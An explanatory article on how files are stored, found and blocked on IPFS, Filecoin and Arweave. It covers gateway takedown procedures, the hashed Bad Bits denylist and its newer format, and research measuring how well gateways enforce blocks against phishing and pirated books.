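# Content removal in IPFS, Filecoin and Arweave storage networks

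## How IPFS, Filecoin and Arweave keep and deliver files

IPFS (the InterPlanetary File System), Filecoin and Arweave are networks that store files on nodes, which are computers running the network's software. The nodes belong to many independent operators. Anyone may start a node, and no operator controls another's disk. On an ordinary website, a complaint to the hosting company can bring a file down because the file's address leads to a machine that the company controls. In these networks, a file's name does not indicate where copies are stored, there may be several copies, and an order to one operator binds only that operator. Someone who has to remove illegal or abusive material needs to know how a file moves through the network and who can stop it along the way.

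The three networks differ most in what keeps a file stored. IPFS itself pays no one to store anything. Filecoin shares much of IPFS's technology but pays operators to hold data for an agreed term. Arweave charges a single fee at upload, which its designers intend to cover storage indefinitely.

### From a file to a CID

Suppose a volunteer wants to publish a one-megabyte PDF of a town's bus timetable from her own IPFS node. When she adds the file, the software cuts it into about four blocks of 256 kB, the default size according to *Towards Decentralised Cloud Storage with IPFS* (Doan, Psaras and colleagues, 2022). It then runs each block through a hash function, normally SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 32-byte number. In practice, no two different inputs produce the same number. The software adds a short prefix that records which hash function was used and how long its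 output is, and the result is the block's content identifier, or CID.

Another small block lists the CIDs of the four pieces, and the hash of that list gives the CID of the whole file, called the root CID. People share the timetable by passing on this root CID.

A block's CID is computed from its bytes, so identical blocks get identical CIDs on every machine. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guardians of the Galaxy* that this gives moderators an advantage over web addresses, because one CID identifies the same object wherever it is stored. The advantage applies only to exact copies, since changing a single byte produces a different CID. Doan and colleagues note that this makes modified versions of a file difficult to detect.

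A CID also identifies only one version of a file. When the town changes its bus timetable, the new version has a new CID. Publishers who want a stable link can use IPNS, the InterPlanetary Name System, in which a name derived from the publisher's cryptographic key points to whatever CID the publisher last chose. The owner of a web domain can do much the same with an entry in the domain's DNS records. Anyone assessing a removal has to check which sort of link a complaint cites, since an IPNS name may later lead to a different file.

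### How another node finds and fetches the file

When the volunteer adds the timetable to IPFS, the only copy stays on the volunteer's node. The node announces that it has a copy by publishing a provider record, an index entry that links a CID to the network address of a node offering that content.

By default the record goes into the distributed hash table (DHT), a shared index spread over IPFS nodes. Nodes and CIDs have positions in the same number space, and the software measures the distance between two positions with XOR, which compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. With four-bit numbers, a CID at 1011 is at distance 0010, or 2, from a node at 1001, and at distance 1000, or 8, from a node at 0011. The first node is closer, so it is the better place for the record. According to *IPFS Amino DHT*, a page by the network measurement group ProbeLab, the publishing node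 finds the 20 nodes closest to the CID and sends them the record. Anyone who later looks for the CID uses the same calculation to find the same group of nodes. The operators of those 20 nodes usually have no connection with the publisher, and their nodes hold only a pointer to the timetable.

A publisher can send the same record to an indexer, a large server that keeps provider records and answers lookups faster than the DHT. When Sokoto and colleagues collected data in late 2023 and early 2024, only one indexer was running, cid.contact. ProbeLab's *IPNI* counted 99.4 billion hashes and 246.3 billion provider records in it on 31 October 2026. That is about two and a half records per hash, but the ratio does not measure how many copies of each file exist, because an indexer keeps a record until the provider removes it, and the record can remain after the copy is gone.

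Suppose a reader elsewhere has the timetable's CID and runs an IPFS node. The node first checks whether any of the nodes it is already connected to, typically a few hundred, has the block. It does this over Bitswap, the protocol nodes use to request and send blocks. This search is quick but often fails for an obscure file. If it does, the node queries the DHT or an indexer for a provider record, connects to the node listed there and downloads the blocks, again over Bitswap. Different blocks can come from different nodes. The reader's software hashes the data it receives and compares the result with the CID, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it.

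After the download, the reader's node holds a cached copy and can serve it to others. Doan and colleagues call such a node a temporary provider. A popular file therefore gains copies as people fetch it.

### Gateways for ordinary browsers

Most people have no IPFS software, so they reach IPFS through a gateway, a web server that fetches data from the network and passes it to an ordinary browser. The browser sends a normal web request containing the CID. If the gateway has the file cached, it sends the file immediately. Otherwise it searches for the file as any other node would, downloads it and forwards it.

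Anyone with a publicly reachable address can run a gateway, and the network can work without gateways, but in practice a few carried much of the traffic. Doan and colleagues report that in 2022 ipfs.io, the best-known gateway, had 3.7 million users and handled more than 805 million requests a week.

That gateway has since closed. In August 2026 Wood and Schmahmann (2026) announced in *The end of IPFS at Shipyard* that Protocol Labs, the company that has led IPFS development, would not renew its funding of their engineering team, Shipyard. Shipyard ran ipfs.io, its sister gateway dweb.link and the bootstrap nodes, which are the first contacts for a node joining the network. Shipyard's IPFS work was to end on 30 September, and Protocol Labs, which owns the domains, would decide what to do with them. According to ProbeLab, both gateways shut down on 21 September and another, w3s.link, on 22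 August. In late November ProbeLab's monitoring tool was probing only two public gateways.

Before the closure, Shipyard had already started redirecting visitors from ipfs.io and dweb.link to inbrowser.link, where the gateway is a program that runs in the visitor's own browser and checks the hashes there. Shipyard's *IPFS Public Gateways are Redirecting to inbrowser.link* (2026) gives three reasons for the change: a central gateway is a single point of failure, requires trust in its operator and depends on outside money. The change matters for content removal because it takes away a point where one company could refuse to serve a file to millions of visitors. At first the program could still fall back on two conventional servers, but ProbeLab reports that these have also been retired.

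### What keeps a file on IPFS

A node's disk space is limited, so its software periodically deletes cached blocks, a process called garbage collection. An operator who wants to keep a file pins it, which exempts it from garbage collection. The reader who fetched the bus timetable without pinning it will eventually lose his copy, but the volunteer who pinned it will keep hers until she removes the pin or her disk fails.

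An IPFS node doesn't have to store any file its operator did not ask for. Doan and colleagues explain that the designers chose this rule partly to spare operators legal trouble over other people's content. As a result, IPFS does not guarantee availability, and unpopular files that nobody pins eventually disappear. If the volunteer's node is the only one with the timetable and she switches it off, the CID is still valid, but nobody can use it to retrieve the file.

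People who don't want to rely on their own machine can use a pinning service, a company that keeps chosen files on its own nodes, usually for a fee. Customers pay the company under a private contract, outside the IPFS protocol, and the company's storage lasts only as long as it runs the service. Infura, a large provider, stopped accepting uploads on 3 August 2026 and set 15 August as the end of all access. MetaMask's *IPFS*, a help page for users of the cryptocurrency wallet, told customers to export their CIDs and pin the files again with another provider. Files could keep their CIDs if customers moved them byte for byte, but any that nobody moved lost whatever protection Infura's pins had given them.

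### Paid storage on Filecoin and Arweave

In Filecoin, a client pays an operator, called a storage provider, to store data for an agreed period. The provider must regularly prove that it still holds the data or face financial penalties. The proofs go to Filecoin's blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and none can rewrite alone. The provider's duty to keep the file ends with the agreed period unless the agreement is renewed. The proofs don't show whether the provider will send the file to a stranger who asks. To make delivery practical, providers publish records to indexers, and Filecoin's *Network indexer* explains that IPFS nodes also use these indexers to locate data. A single search by CID can therefore find both a bus timetable on a Filecoin provider's disks and the copy on the volunteer's node.

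Arweave is meant to hold data "for the maximum possible term, without change", according to its designers' own description, *Arweave* (Williams, Kedia and colleagues, 2023). An uploader's software splits the file into 256 KiB chunks, hashes them into a tree much as IPFS does, and puts the root hash into a signed transaction. The uploader pays once into a fund that the designers call a storage endowment, which pays for storage over time on the expectation that storage will keep getting cheaper. After a miner (a node that adds new blocks of transactions to Arweave's blockchain) confirms the transaction, other nodes copy the data their operators choose to hold, with an incentive to do so because mining rewards depend on proving access to stored data. The blockchain permanently records only the transaction and its root hash. The file's data sits on the disks of nodes whose operators chose to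 copy it, and each operator can set a content policy that excludes it.

### Four things that "removed" can mean

A person can retrieve a file when they can find and reach at least one node that holds all of it and will serve it. People say that a file "has been removed" when any of these conditions fails somewhere, so such reports can be true while a copy remains online.

Suppose the town withdraws the old bus timetable and asks everyone to stop distributing it. Three IPFS nodes hold copies: the volunteer's, a pinning service's and the reader's, which has the file only in its cache.

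**A gateway blocks the file.** Only the gateway's operator can do this, usually by adding the file's CID to a denylist, a list of identifiers that the operator's software refuses to fetch or serve. Visitors to that gateway get an error page, but all three copies remain in place, and other gateways and anyone with an IPFS node can still fetch them. Shutting down a gateway altogether doesn't change how long the copies last either, so the closure of ipfs.io deleted nothing from other people's nodes.

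**Lookups no longer find the file.** A holder can stop lookups from leading to its own copy by no longer publishing provider records. Records in the DHT expire unless the holder renews them, but the holder has to withdraw those in an indexer. An indexer's operator can also refuse to return a record, which blocks that route for everyone who relies on the indexer. Blocking a record in the DHT is harder because about 20 unrelated nodes hold it, and if one operator refuses to return it, the others still can. Even if no records remain, the volunteer's node may still have the timetable, and nodes already connected to hers can get it over Bitswap.

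An investigator who relies only on a lookup can just as easily report a copy that no longer exists. If the pinning service deletes its copy but leaves its entry in the indexer, lookups will still list the service as a provider. The only way to check that the listed node has a complete copy is to request all the blocks from it, since it may hold only some of them.

**One holder has deleted its copy.** Whoever controls the disk decides whether to delete the data, and a court or regulator with power over that operator can compel deletion. After an IPFS node removes a pin, the file's blocks stay on the disk until garbage collection runs. Any block that also belongs to another pinned file remains even then, because the node stores identical blocks only once. When a pinning service has deleted its copy, volunteers and readers may still hold theirs until their own nodes remove them. A Filecoin storage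 provider or an Arweave node operator can likewise delete data from its own machines but not from anyone else's.

**No copy is left.** Nobody can order this unless one person controls every copy. It happens when every holder deletes the file, or through neglect, as when the pinning service's customer stops paying, the reader's cache clears and the volunteer's laptop fails. On IPFS, files nobody cares about usually disappear this way. Filecoin's paid terms and Arweave's endowment exist to prevent it. The file may also return, since anyone who kept the PDF on a memory stick can add it to IPFS again, and with the same settings the software will compute the same CID.

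Confirming that no copy of a file is left is harder than removing every copy. A node that is switched off during a search can come back with its files intact, and many nodes behind home routers do not accept incoming connections. Periodic crawls cited by Doan and colleagues each found roughly 17,000 reachable IPFS nodes in 2022, when Protocol Labs estimated that more than 230,000 were active in a week. One figure covers a single crawl and the other covers seven days, but the gap is wide enough that a search that finds no copy of the timetable is good evidence only about the nodes it could reach.

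## How a complaint becomes a block at an IPFS gateway

The operators of the ipfs.io and dweb.link gateways published a takedown procedure, which applied until both gateways shut down on 21 September 2026. Other gateway operators can still use the same denylist and blocking software, so the procedure remains a good guide to what happens after someone reports a file.

### From the report to the 410 error

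Suppose a fraudster copies a town's bus timetable page, adds a form that asks for card numbers, publishes the result on IPFS and texts people an ipfs.io link to it. A resident who spots the fraud can report it to the gateway's takedown team by web form or email. According to the March 2026 version of the IPFS project's policy page for the gateways, the report should include the CID or full link and the reason for reporting it. Phishing is one of the banned categories, along with malware, spam, copyright or privacy infringement, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unlawful obscene material. A final category covers anything "reasonably likely to cause or increase the risk of harm", which leaves reviewers a good deal of discretion.

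Copyright complaints must also meet the requirements of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that shields online services from liability for their users' infringements if they act on proper notices. A proper notice identifies the work and the infringing copy, gives contact details and includes a signed statement that the complaint is accurate. An older IPFS copyright form accepts reports only from the owner or an authorised representative, so a reader who finds a pirated textbook has to tell the publisher.

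The resident gets an automatic receipt. A member of the takedown team checks that the report is genuine and compares the page with the policy. If the reviewer upholds the report, the team adds the page's CID to Bad Bits, which it publishes at a public web address. Once the gateway servers have read the new entry, they answer requests for that CID with HTTP status 410 ("Gone"), the standard code for permanently removed content. The policy sets no deadline for any of these steps.

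When the resident opens the link again, she may still see the fraudulent page because her browser kept a copy from the first visit. The policy recommends checking in a private window or with a command-line tool. A 410 error points to a denylist, but a timeout may only mean that the gateway couldn't find the file in time, and the same link could work an hour later.

The operators handled takedowns for ipfs.io and dweb.link, and told people to send complaints about any other gateway to the owner of its domain. According to their policy, a "properly-configured" gateway running their open-source code will also block whatever they have blocked, but they cannot guarantee that other gateways are configured that way. The code of conduct behind the two gateways does not apply to all IPFS nodes or to the network as a whole, according to *Bad Bits*, the Protocol Labs page that presents the denylist.

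Small gateways often have no complaint form. According to *IPFS Runbook*, one operator's internal manual, the operator receives abuse reports from hosting companies, Google and Cloudflare, and its staff keep their own denylist in response. Someone who can't identify a gateway's operator may therefore still reach them through the server's hosting company.

### Why the list is hashed

A person needs only a CID to request a file from IPFS, so a public list of the CIDs of abusive files would also be a directory of them. *Blocklist Requirements & Governance*, an early working-group draft from 2023, treats this as a legal constraint, on the grounds that nobody can lawfully block child sexual abuse material by distributing a list of where to find it.

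Bad Bits avoids the problem by publishing a hash of each identifier. A gateway can hash the CID a visitor requests and check whether the result is on the list, but nobody can reverse an entry to recover the CID. People call these entries double-hashed because a CID already contains a hash of the data.

The protection is partial, because anyone who already has a large collection of CIDs can hash them all and learn which ones are on the list. In a margin comment on the draft, one participant mentions private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. This would hide the list better but would require more work for every lookup.

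### One match, step by step

The same CID can appear in more than one spelling. Older CIDs begin with "Qm" and use an alphabet of 58 characters, while most newer ones begin with "baf" and use 32. The two lines below both name an empty folder, about as harmless an object as IPFS contains:

`QmUNLLsPACCz1vLxQVkXqqLX5R1X345qqfHbsf67hvA3Nn`

`bafybeiczsscdsbs7ffqz55asqdf3smv6klcw3gofszvwlyarci47bgf354`

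A hash function would turn these two strings into unrelated numbers, so a list that contained the hash of one would miss a request for the other. The software has to convert every CID to a single spelling first, a step known as normalisation. Protocol Labs still documents the recipe that the original Bad Bits format used:

entry = SHA-256( CID in the newer spelling + "/" + path, if any )

Suppose someone had put the empty folder on the list, and a visitor asks a gateway for it by the "Qm" name.

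1. The software converts the name to the "bafy" spelling.
2. It adds a slash. The visitor asked for no file inside the folder, so nothing follows the slash.
3. It runs the resulting 60 characters through SHA-256 and writes the output as 64 hexadecimal digits.
4. It looks for those 64 digits among the entries, finds them and returns the 410 error.

A request that used the "bafy" name would need no conversion and would produce the same digits. If the request had named a file after the slash, the digits would be different, so a file inside a folder needs its own entry under this method.

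Every empty folder on IPFS has this CID, and identical copies of a logo, font or piece of code also share a CID, so a careless entry can damage legitimate sites. The fraudulent timetable page, for example, probably reuses the town's own logo. If the genuine page is also on IPFS and the reviewer lists the logo's CID along with the fraudulent page's, the genuine page loses its logo at every gateway that applies the list. To avoid this, the reviewer needs to list only the CID of the page that contains the card form.

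### What the newer format adds

The original format could express only hashed CIDs and paths. Bad Bits now uses its successor, the Compact Denylist Format, which is a plain text file with one rule per line. The format is better known as IPIP-383, after the proposal that introduced it. An IPIP is a formal proposal to change IPFS's specifications.

Operators can mix hashed rules with readable ones. The documentation of Kubo, the most widely used IPFS node program, gives an example that blocks a single image in a folder, "927 - Standards.png". Readable rules suit a private list or content that nobody minds naming, and they are much easier to check by eye. The format also allows brief information about the list and hints about how software should treat an entry.

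Most usefully for content removal, a rule can block an IPNS name or a web domain as well as a CID. A block on the fake timetable page's CID stops matching as soon as the fraudster edits the page, but if he distributes the page under an IPNS name, a block on that name keeps working after every edit. The name block only stops visitors who use that name, so a careful operator also blocks the CID of each version.

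When the working group wrote its draft, IPIP-383 had a competing proposal, IPIP-298, for a more structured file that would be distributed over IPFS and carry more information about each entry. The group thought both improved on the original format, but that neither was precise enough for different programs to apply in exactly the same way. It worried that a list that blocks correctly in one program might silently fail in another, exposing an operator to fines or prison. Protocol Labs now lists Kubo and Rainbow, the program that ipfs.io ran, among those that support IPIP-383.

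### From the web server to the node

Until 2023 the public gateways blocked content in the web server that stood between visitors and the IPFS node. The server compared the address in each request with its rules and rejected requests that matched. This stopped browsers, but the rules did not apply to the node itself, which could still exchange the same data blocks with other IPFS nodes.

In 2023 developers moved the check into the node software with a component called NOpfs, which reads IPIP-383 files. With NOpfs, a Kubo node now returns an error when a browser or local user asks for a denied CID. When it exchanges blocks with other nodes over Bitswap, it neither requests nor sends denied ones. It also refuses to look up denied IPNS names.

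The block does not affect the DHT. According to the documentation, a publicly reachable Kubo node will normally continue to accept provider records for a denied CID and give them to anyone who asks. The operator's node won't serve the fraudulent page, but it may help someone find a node that will. The operator can avoid this by setting Kubo to use the DHT without storing any of its records, though this only stops that one node from helping people find the page.

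A gateway blocks content only if its operator turns blocking on. Kubo's official version comes with no denylist enabled, and its documentation calls blocking "an opt-in decision". The reasoning is set out in the working group's draft, under which no central body should control blocking and no operator should have to use a particular list unless the law requires it, because states and companies could abuse any blocking mechanism for censorship. A list built into the most popular program would give its maintainers influence over thousands of machines. Without one, complainants can't assume that a gateway blocks anything just because it runs Kubo. According to web3.storage, which ran the w3s.link gateway until it closed, most gateways avoid moderating content as far as they can, with Bad Bits as the exception.

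### Why an allowlist is stronger

A denylist lets through everything that nobody has reported yet. The Kubo documentation compares updating one to playing whack-a-mole, and recommends an allowlist to any operator whose gateway "only needs to serve a known set of content". One setting makes the gateway serve only files already on its own node and answer every other request with a 404 "Not Found" error.

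A gateway with a denylist serves files it has never seen, while one with an allowlist refuses them. Suppose the town runs a gateway for its own timetables and council minutes. If it uses a denylist, the fraudster can send people a link to the fake timetable through the town's own domain, which makes the fraud more convincing. The link works until someone complains and the operator adds an entry to the denylist. If the gateway uses an allowlist, links to the fake timetable or an edited copy of it never work.

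An allowlist is no use to a gateway meant to fetch anything on IPFS, as ipfs.io was. But many organisations run gateways only to publish their own material. Someone who deals with repeated complaints about such a gateway may do more good by asking the operator to use an allowlist than by sending another list of CIDs to block. The operator would also no longer have to judge strangers' files.

### How blocking goes wrong

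Some complaints list links that the gateway has never served. In 2023 publishers sent notices about 7,350 links to the company hosting a small gateway that belonged to a programmer named Stanley. TorrentFreak's *Publishers Carpet-Bomb IPFS Gateway Operators With DMCA Notices* reports that he searched his server's logs for the CIDs in those links and found that nobody had ever requested any of them. None of the links he tried worked. Notices like these are easy to produce because anyone can combine a CID with the domain name of any gateway and get something that looks like a link to a hosted file. They still waste the recipient's time, and a hosting company that doesn't understand gateways may treat them as proof that its customer stores thousands of pirated books.

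Blocks can also cover too much. NFT.Storage (2022), a storage service with its own gateway, praised CIDs as an elegant way to block one file wherever it is stored, but also described Google blocking a gateway's whole domain because of individual malicious files. Gateways try to prevent this by giving each CID its own subdomain and adding their domain to the Public Suffix List, which tells browsers and filters to treat each subdomain as a separate site. A filter that ignores the list treats thousands of unrelated publishers as one site. *Decentralize BadBits*, a grant proposal adapted from an earlier text by the developer Vasco Santos, describes internet providers blocking entire gateways for this reason over several years. If a gateway is slow to deal with one phishing page, all the other files it delivers may therefore be blocked too.

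A block can fail to take effect even after a reviewer has approved it. While Kubo is running, it loads only new lines appended to denylist files that existed when it started. If an operator inserts the new CID in the middle of a file or puts it in a new file, the fraudulent page will still load until someone restarts the node. To be sure the block works, the operator or the complainant has to request the CID afterwards and check for the error.

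Deleting a mistaken entry from the list also has no effect until the gateway software restarts. A publisher whose page was listed by mistake may therefore have to wait for each gateway's operator to restart it, even after the list's maintainers have admitted the error.

### Who decides what goes on the list

Protocol Labs started Bad Bits in 2021. *Content Moderation in IPFS* (Sokoto, Balduf and Trautwein, 2024) reports more than 400,000 entries by January 2024, the latest count available. That is an average of roughly 350 or more a day since the list began. The grant proposal describes staff reviewing emails and web forms by hand. They may have worked quickly, but it is more plausible that many entries came from bulk notices like the ones Stanley received. Outsiders can't tell which, because the entries are hashes.

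The working group recorded repeated complaints from operators that Bad Bits is "basically one big list with unclear governance and no transparency". The list mixes copyright claims, privacy requests, malware and breaches of a code of conduct. An operator in a country with different copyright rules may want to block the malware but not the disputed books, and can't tell them apart because the entries are hashed. The list comes with no explanation of how reviewers decide or how a publisher might appeal. Kubo also doesn't show visitors why it refused a file, although operators can find in its logs which line of which list caused the refusal.

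The draft proposes replacing the single list with many, each kept by a different body for one purpose. A charity might maintain a list of child abuse material, and a security group a list of phishing pages. Each operator would choose which lists to apply and could make exceptions. Every list would have to state its purpose, a contact, its governance and appeals process, when it was last updated and how often to expect updates. These requirements are meant to avoid the problems of the email blocklists of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when a wrongly listed server could be unusable for weeks because appeals were slow. The draft also suggests that independent parties test gateways with a few known CIDs and publish which gateways enforce the lists they subscribe to.

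A later proposal, *Decentralize BadBits*, reported that software could already combine several lists, but that Bad Bits was still the only one published in the new format. Error messages on any gateway directed people to Protocol Labs' central process, even if another company ran the gateway. The proposal was a request for $30,000 to design and prototype "takedown receipts". A gateway that blocked a file would sign a short record of the CID, the reason, the time and its own identity, and link it to the entry in its denylist. Other gateways could then automatically follow, for instance, every malware finding from an operator they trust but no copyright claims.

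The proposed receipts would address the complaint about missing reasons and give publishers someone to contact. They would also bring back the problem that hashing solved, because the sample receipt contains the CID in readable form and receipts would be publicly accessible through the DHT. That is tolerable for a phishing page, but for child sexual abuse material it would create the directory that the working group said nobody could lawfully distribute. Receipts for such files would need to carry the hashed identifier or stay private.

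Splitting the list also makes reporting harder for complainants. When gateways share a single list, one accepted report reaches all of them. If there are twenty lists, the resident who reports the fake timetable page has to find the right one for phishing and hope that the gateways fraudsters use subscribe to it. Automatic sharing between gateways would partly solve this problem, but only once enough operators take part.

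### Bad Bits after Shipyard

It was unclear who was responsible for what even before Shipyard gave up its IPFS work at the end of September 2026. In February 2026, the Bad Bits page described the gateways as run by the IPFS Foundation and Protocol Labs, and assigned all reports to a takedown team at Protocol Labs. The gateway policy of March 2026 instead named Shipyard as their maintainer on behalf of the IPFS Foundation. The most likely explanation is that Shipyard ran the servers that applied the Bad Bits list, while people at Protocol Labs decided what went on it.

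Wood and Schmahmann don't mention Bad Bits in their closure announcement, though they say Shipyard would stop operating unnamed "related services". Protocol Labs has probably been the list's maintainer since then, because it owns the gateways' domains and infrastructure, but the announcement doesn't name anyone who would review new reports. An email to the old abuse address may not lead to a new entry, so complainants should write directly to the gateway in question.

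Kubo and Rainbow also no longer have dedicated maintainers for bug fixes or releases, according to the same announcement. Lists already on operators' machines still work, and operators can add their own entries, but a fault in the blocking code may now go unfixed until a volunteer repairs it.

In case a list's publisher went out of business, the working group wanted the software to warn operators when the list had gone too long without an update, and perhaps to stop serving files altogether after a set limit. Kubo's documentation describes no such warning. If Bad Bits is no longer updated, a gateway that relies on it will keep blocking the old entries but let new phishing pages through, and its operator will find out only from the date of the last entry or from complaints.

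## How much gateway blocking achieves

The best evidence on what Bad Bits achieved dates from late 2023 and early 2024, when the list was growing fast. Sokoto and colleagues measured how long abusive files circulated before they were added to the list, and how many gateways then refused to serve them. Former Protocol Labs researchers supplied details from the company's takedown emails, and Protocol Labs reviewed the methods and the manuscript. The researchers therefore had access that outsiders normally lack, but their study was not fully independent of the company whose list it assessed.

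### What was on the list

The entries in Bad Bits are hashes of CIDs, so the researchers first had to find out which CIDs they stood for. Since mid-2021 a modified IPFS node had been logging the CIDs that other nodes requested over Bitswap, about a billion different ones. Separate logs from the DHT covered 120 million. The researchers hashed every logged CID and compared the results with Bad Bits. They identified 411,522 files, or 99.98% of the list, so hashing hides almost nothing from someone with logs that large.

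They then added 16,128 CIDs from phishing links that anti-phishing services such as OpenPhish and PhishTank collected. After removing duplicates, they had 417,912 CIDs. They did not download anything that a complainant reported as child sexual abuse material, and they worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that handles such reports. They managed to download 368,762 of the files, about 88%, so most of the material that Protocol Labs refused to serve was still on the network.

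About 88% of the CIDs were listed for copyright reasons and 5.8% for phishing. Another 255 CIDs, or 0.06%, were listed for terrorist material, and less than 0.01% for potential child sexual abuse material. Nearly three quarters of the downloaded files were PDFs, mostly academic articles and textbooks. The researchers traced many of these to shadow libraries, which offer books and papers without the publishers' permission. These libraries had moved large collections to IPFS. The phishing pages imitated 195 different services, and about half of the pages targeted email accounts.

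These shares are approximate because takedown records and malware scanners could label fewer than half of the files. The researchers had a language model sort the other 195,000 using each file's type and a short description. The copyright share is probably about right, because a textbook on a list of reported files is most likely there at its publisher's request. The very small categories could be off by a large factor.

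Almost 90% of the Bad Bits entries dated from 2023, when about 1,000 were added a day. Bulk copyright notices account for most of this growth, since a copyright email named up to eight times as many CIDs as a phishing email. Reviewers screened the emails and accepted more than 60% of them between 22 October 2023 and 11 January 2024, but most of the CIDs named in the emails had not reached the list by the end of that period. Some may still have been waiting for review.

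### Two years before anyone complained

Half of the CIDs that Protocol Labs added to the blocklist were on it within 24 hours of being reported. But by the time a CID was added, an average of 713 days had passed since it first appeared in the researchers' logs.

Suppose a reader first requests a pirated textbook on 1 January 2022. The publisher notices it and sends a report on 14 December 2023, and a reviewer lists the CID the next day. The listing comes 713 days after the first request, but 712 of those days passed before the publisher complained, so faster reviewing would hardly have shortened the delay.

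Sokoto and colleagues describe the 713 days as time during which the content was available, but their logs don't fully support this. A logged request shows that somebody wanted a file, not whether any node could supply it that day, so the figure could overstate availability. It could also understate it, since the logs begin only in 2021 and some files may have been circulating earlier.

The average also mixes different kinds of harm. Most of the entries are books, which people keep downloading for years, so even a late block prevents some copying. A phishing page may reach most of its victims within days of the first text messages, so a block a week later may protect hardly anyone. Anti-phishing services were much faster, listing most of the phishing links they handled in less than a day. They have many more people reporting to them and look for only a few kinds of threat.

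### Which gateways refused the listed files

To test enforcement, the researchers assembled a list of 431 gateways. Some came from the IPFS project's public list, and others appeared only in phishing reports or records of domain-name lookups. On each day of January 2024 they requested a sample of 10,000 CIDs, 5,000 from Bad Bits and 5,000 known only to the anti-phishing services. Their software requested only the response headers, so they downloaded no illegal material.

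A file counted as blocked if the gateway returned status 410 or 451 ("Unavailable For Legal Reasons"), and as available if it returned 200 ("OK"). Any other response, or no response within ten seconds, counted as a failure. Most failures occurred because no node had the file any longer.

| Operator of the gateway | Bad Bits CIDs blocked | CIDs known only to anti-phishing services blocked |
|---|---|---|
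| Protocol Labs | nearly 100% | none |
| Large content-delivery companies | about 18% | up to 7% |
| Others on the IPFS project's public list | under 20% | about 18% on average |
| Unlisted gateways | about 18% | about 18% on average |

Content-delivery companies run servers around the world that speed up other firms' websites. They have abuse departments and lawyers, so their low figure is harder to excuse than a hobbyist's.

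Protocol Labs' gateways refused almost everything on the company's own Bad Bits list, the best result in the table, but none of the 5,000 phishing CIDs that only other services had found, which was the worst. Checking only whether ipfs.io enforced Bad Bits would therefore have suggested that blocking worked, even though the gateway gave users no protection from fraudulent pages that nobody had yet reported to Protocol Labs, including any that an anti-phishing service had listed days before. The researchers suspect that other operators blocked some of those pages because they feared that Google would otherwise block their whole domain.

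The blocking rates count only files that a gateway openly refused to serve, so they understate how many files visitors could not open. At a gateway with an 18% blocking rate, many of the other 82% of requests failed because the file was no longer available. Refusals by a gateway with an allowlist would also have counted as failures rather than blocks, because such a gateway returns a 404 error for anything it does not host.

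Every gateway the researchers tested also recognised a listed CID in its older spelling. However, blocking one identifier does not block the same data under a different identifier.

### Whom a gateway block protects

Listed files made up 0.034% of the CIDs requested on IPFS. On an average day, the Bitswap logs contained about 14,000 listed CIDs and 42 million others. Nearly all of the listed ones were copyrighted works.

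Requests for listed content over Bitswap grew eightfold between January 2021 and November 2023, to almost two million a month. By January 2024, about half of these requests were for phishing pages, although phishing made up less than 6% of the listed CIDs. Blocking one busy phishing page can prevent more harm than blocking thousands of textbooks that nobody requests.

Phishing also depends on gateways much more than book piracy does. The victim of a fake timetable page has no IPFS software and doesn't know that IPFS is involved, so the fraud fails if the gateway in the link refuses the page. Someone who wants a particular textbook can install an IPFS node, and the shadow libraries encourage their users to do so. For one of the ten busiest gateways, Sokoto and colleagues attributed 99% of the requests they could see to phishing. That probably overstates phishing's share of all gateway traffic,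 because their records covered only links with the CID in the domain name, and more than 80% of the phishing links they had collected took that form.

An operator with limited time should therefore deal with phishing reports first. Blocking books reduces casual downloads through the operator's gateway but does not stop the libraries' more committed readers.

### Warning lists that block the wrong thing

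To protect users from phishing, several browsers check Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous addresses, before they open a page. The researchers combined the CIDs in their data with the gateways they knew of and submitted the resulting links to Google's service. It blocked 56 gateways completely and none of the submitted links on the others.

About 95% of the 56 gateways Google blocked were already offline, so its warnings covered roughly three working ones. Those few did no filtering, which may be why Google blocked them. Blocking a gateway also cuts off harmless files, and the fraudulent page remains available through any other gateway that will fetch it.

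The anti-phishing services made the opposite mistake by listing mostly complete links, with both the gateway's domain and the CID. These entries don't block unrelated content, but they miss the same page at a different gateway because the address is different.

Sokoto and colleagues propose that both kinds of service keep lists of CIDs. Software could then combine each CID with every known gateway domain to produce the addresses a browser should refuse. With the 431 gateways in the study, one reported page would give 431 addresses, and blocking them would not affect other publishers' files. Somebody would have to keep the list of gateways up to date, which is difficult because companies sell gateways that a customer can set up in minutes.

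They also suggest that Bad Bits automatically import CIDs from the anti-phishing services. In a simulation on their historical data, the combined list identified 227% more phishing CIDs, and the average delay before listing fell by 43%. The simulation credited each CID to the list that had included it first. It did not measure how many harmless files an automatic import would block, and a careless entry in one feed would spread to every gateway that used the combined list.

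Sharing could also help security services. VirusTotal, which checks files against many security scanners, had no record of 58% of the files when the researchers first submitted the files' hashes. Two weeks later, it had labelled another 3,618 of the files as malicious.

### What takedown counts leave out

Cloudflare, a large content-delivery company, opened a public IPFS gateway in 2018. TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare IPFS ‘Takedowns’ Skyrocket, But Not For Long* reports that the company disabled access to IPFS content 1,073 times in the first half of 2022 and 1,142 times in the second. In the first half of 2023 it acted on 10,139 abuse reports, almost nine times as many as in the previous six months. Copyright entries in Bad Bits also surged that year.

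Cloudflare did not delete any files in these actions, which journalists and rights holders often call takedowns. Cloudflare's *Distributed Web Gateway and Resolver Terms of Use* state that the company "cannot remove material from the Internet" and may only disable access through its own service. The counts also do not include how many people had been opening the files.

Small operators' records suggest that nobody had requested many of the blocked files through their gateways. Sean Lang, who ran a gateway but published and pinned nothing on it, wrote in a GitHub post quoted by TorrentFreak that he was blocking 12,367 files, almost all of them books. He found in his traffic logs that visitors had never requested the vast majority of the files named in the notices. Stanley, the programmer who received notices about 7,350 links in a single day, found the same in his own logs. A complainant who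 counted all these notices as successes would report close to 20,000 blocked or reported files, even though the notices had almost no effect on what anyone could read.

The notices led Stanley to close his gateway, Hardbin, the same week. Answering complaints had made it "less fun to run and more like hard work". Hardbin's users also lost its service for sharing encrypted notes. The notices had named three publishers, Wolters Kluwer Health, Elsevier's subsidiary Knovel and the engineering association IEEE, but none of their books became harder to find on IPFS.

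A rights holder could avoid much of this waste by testing each link with a header-only request, as Sokoto and colleagues did, and reporting only the links that work. A short list of working links is also more persuasive to a volunteer than thousands of addresses his server has never handled.

### When the browser fetches the file itself

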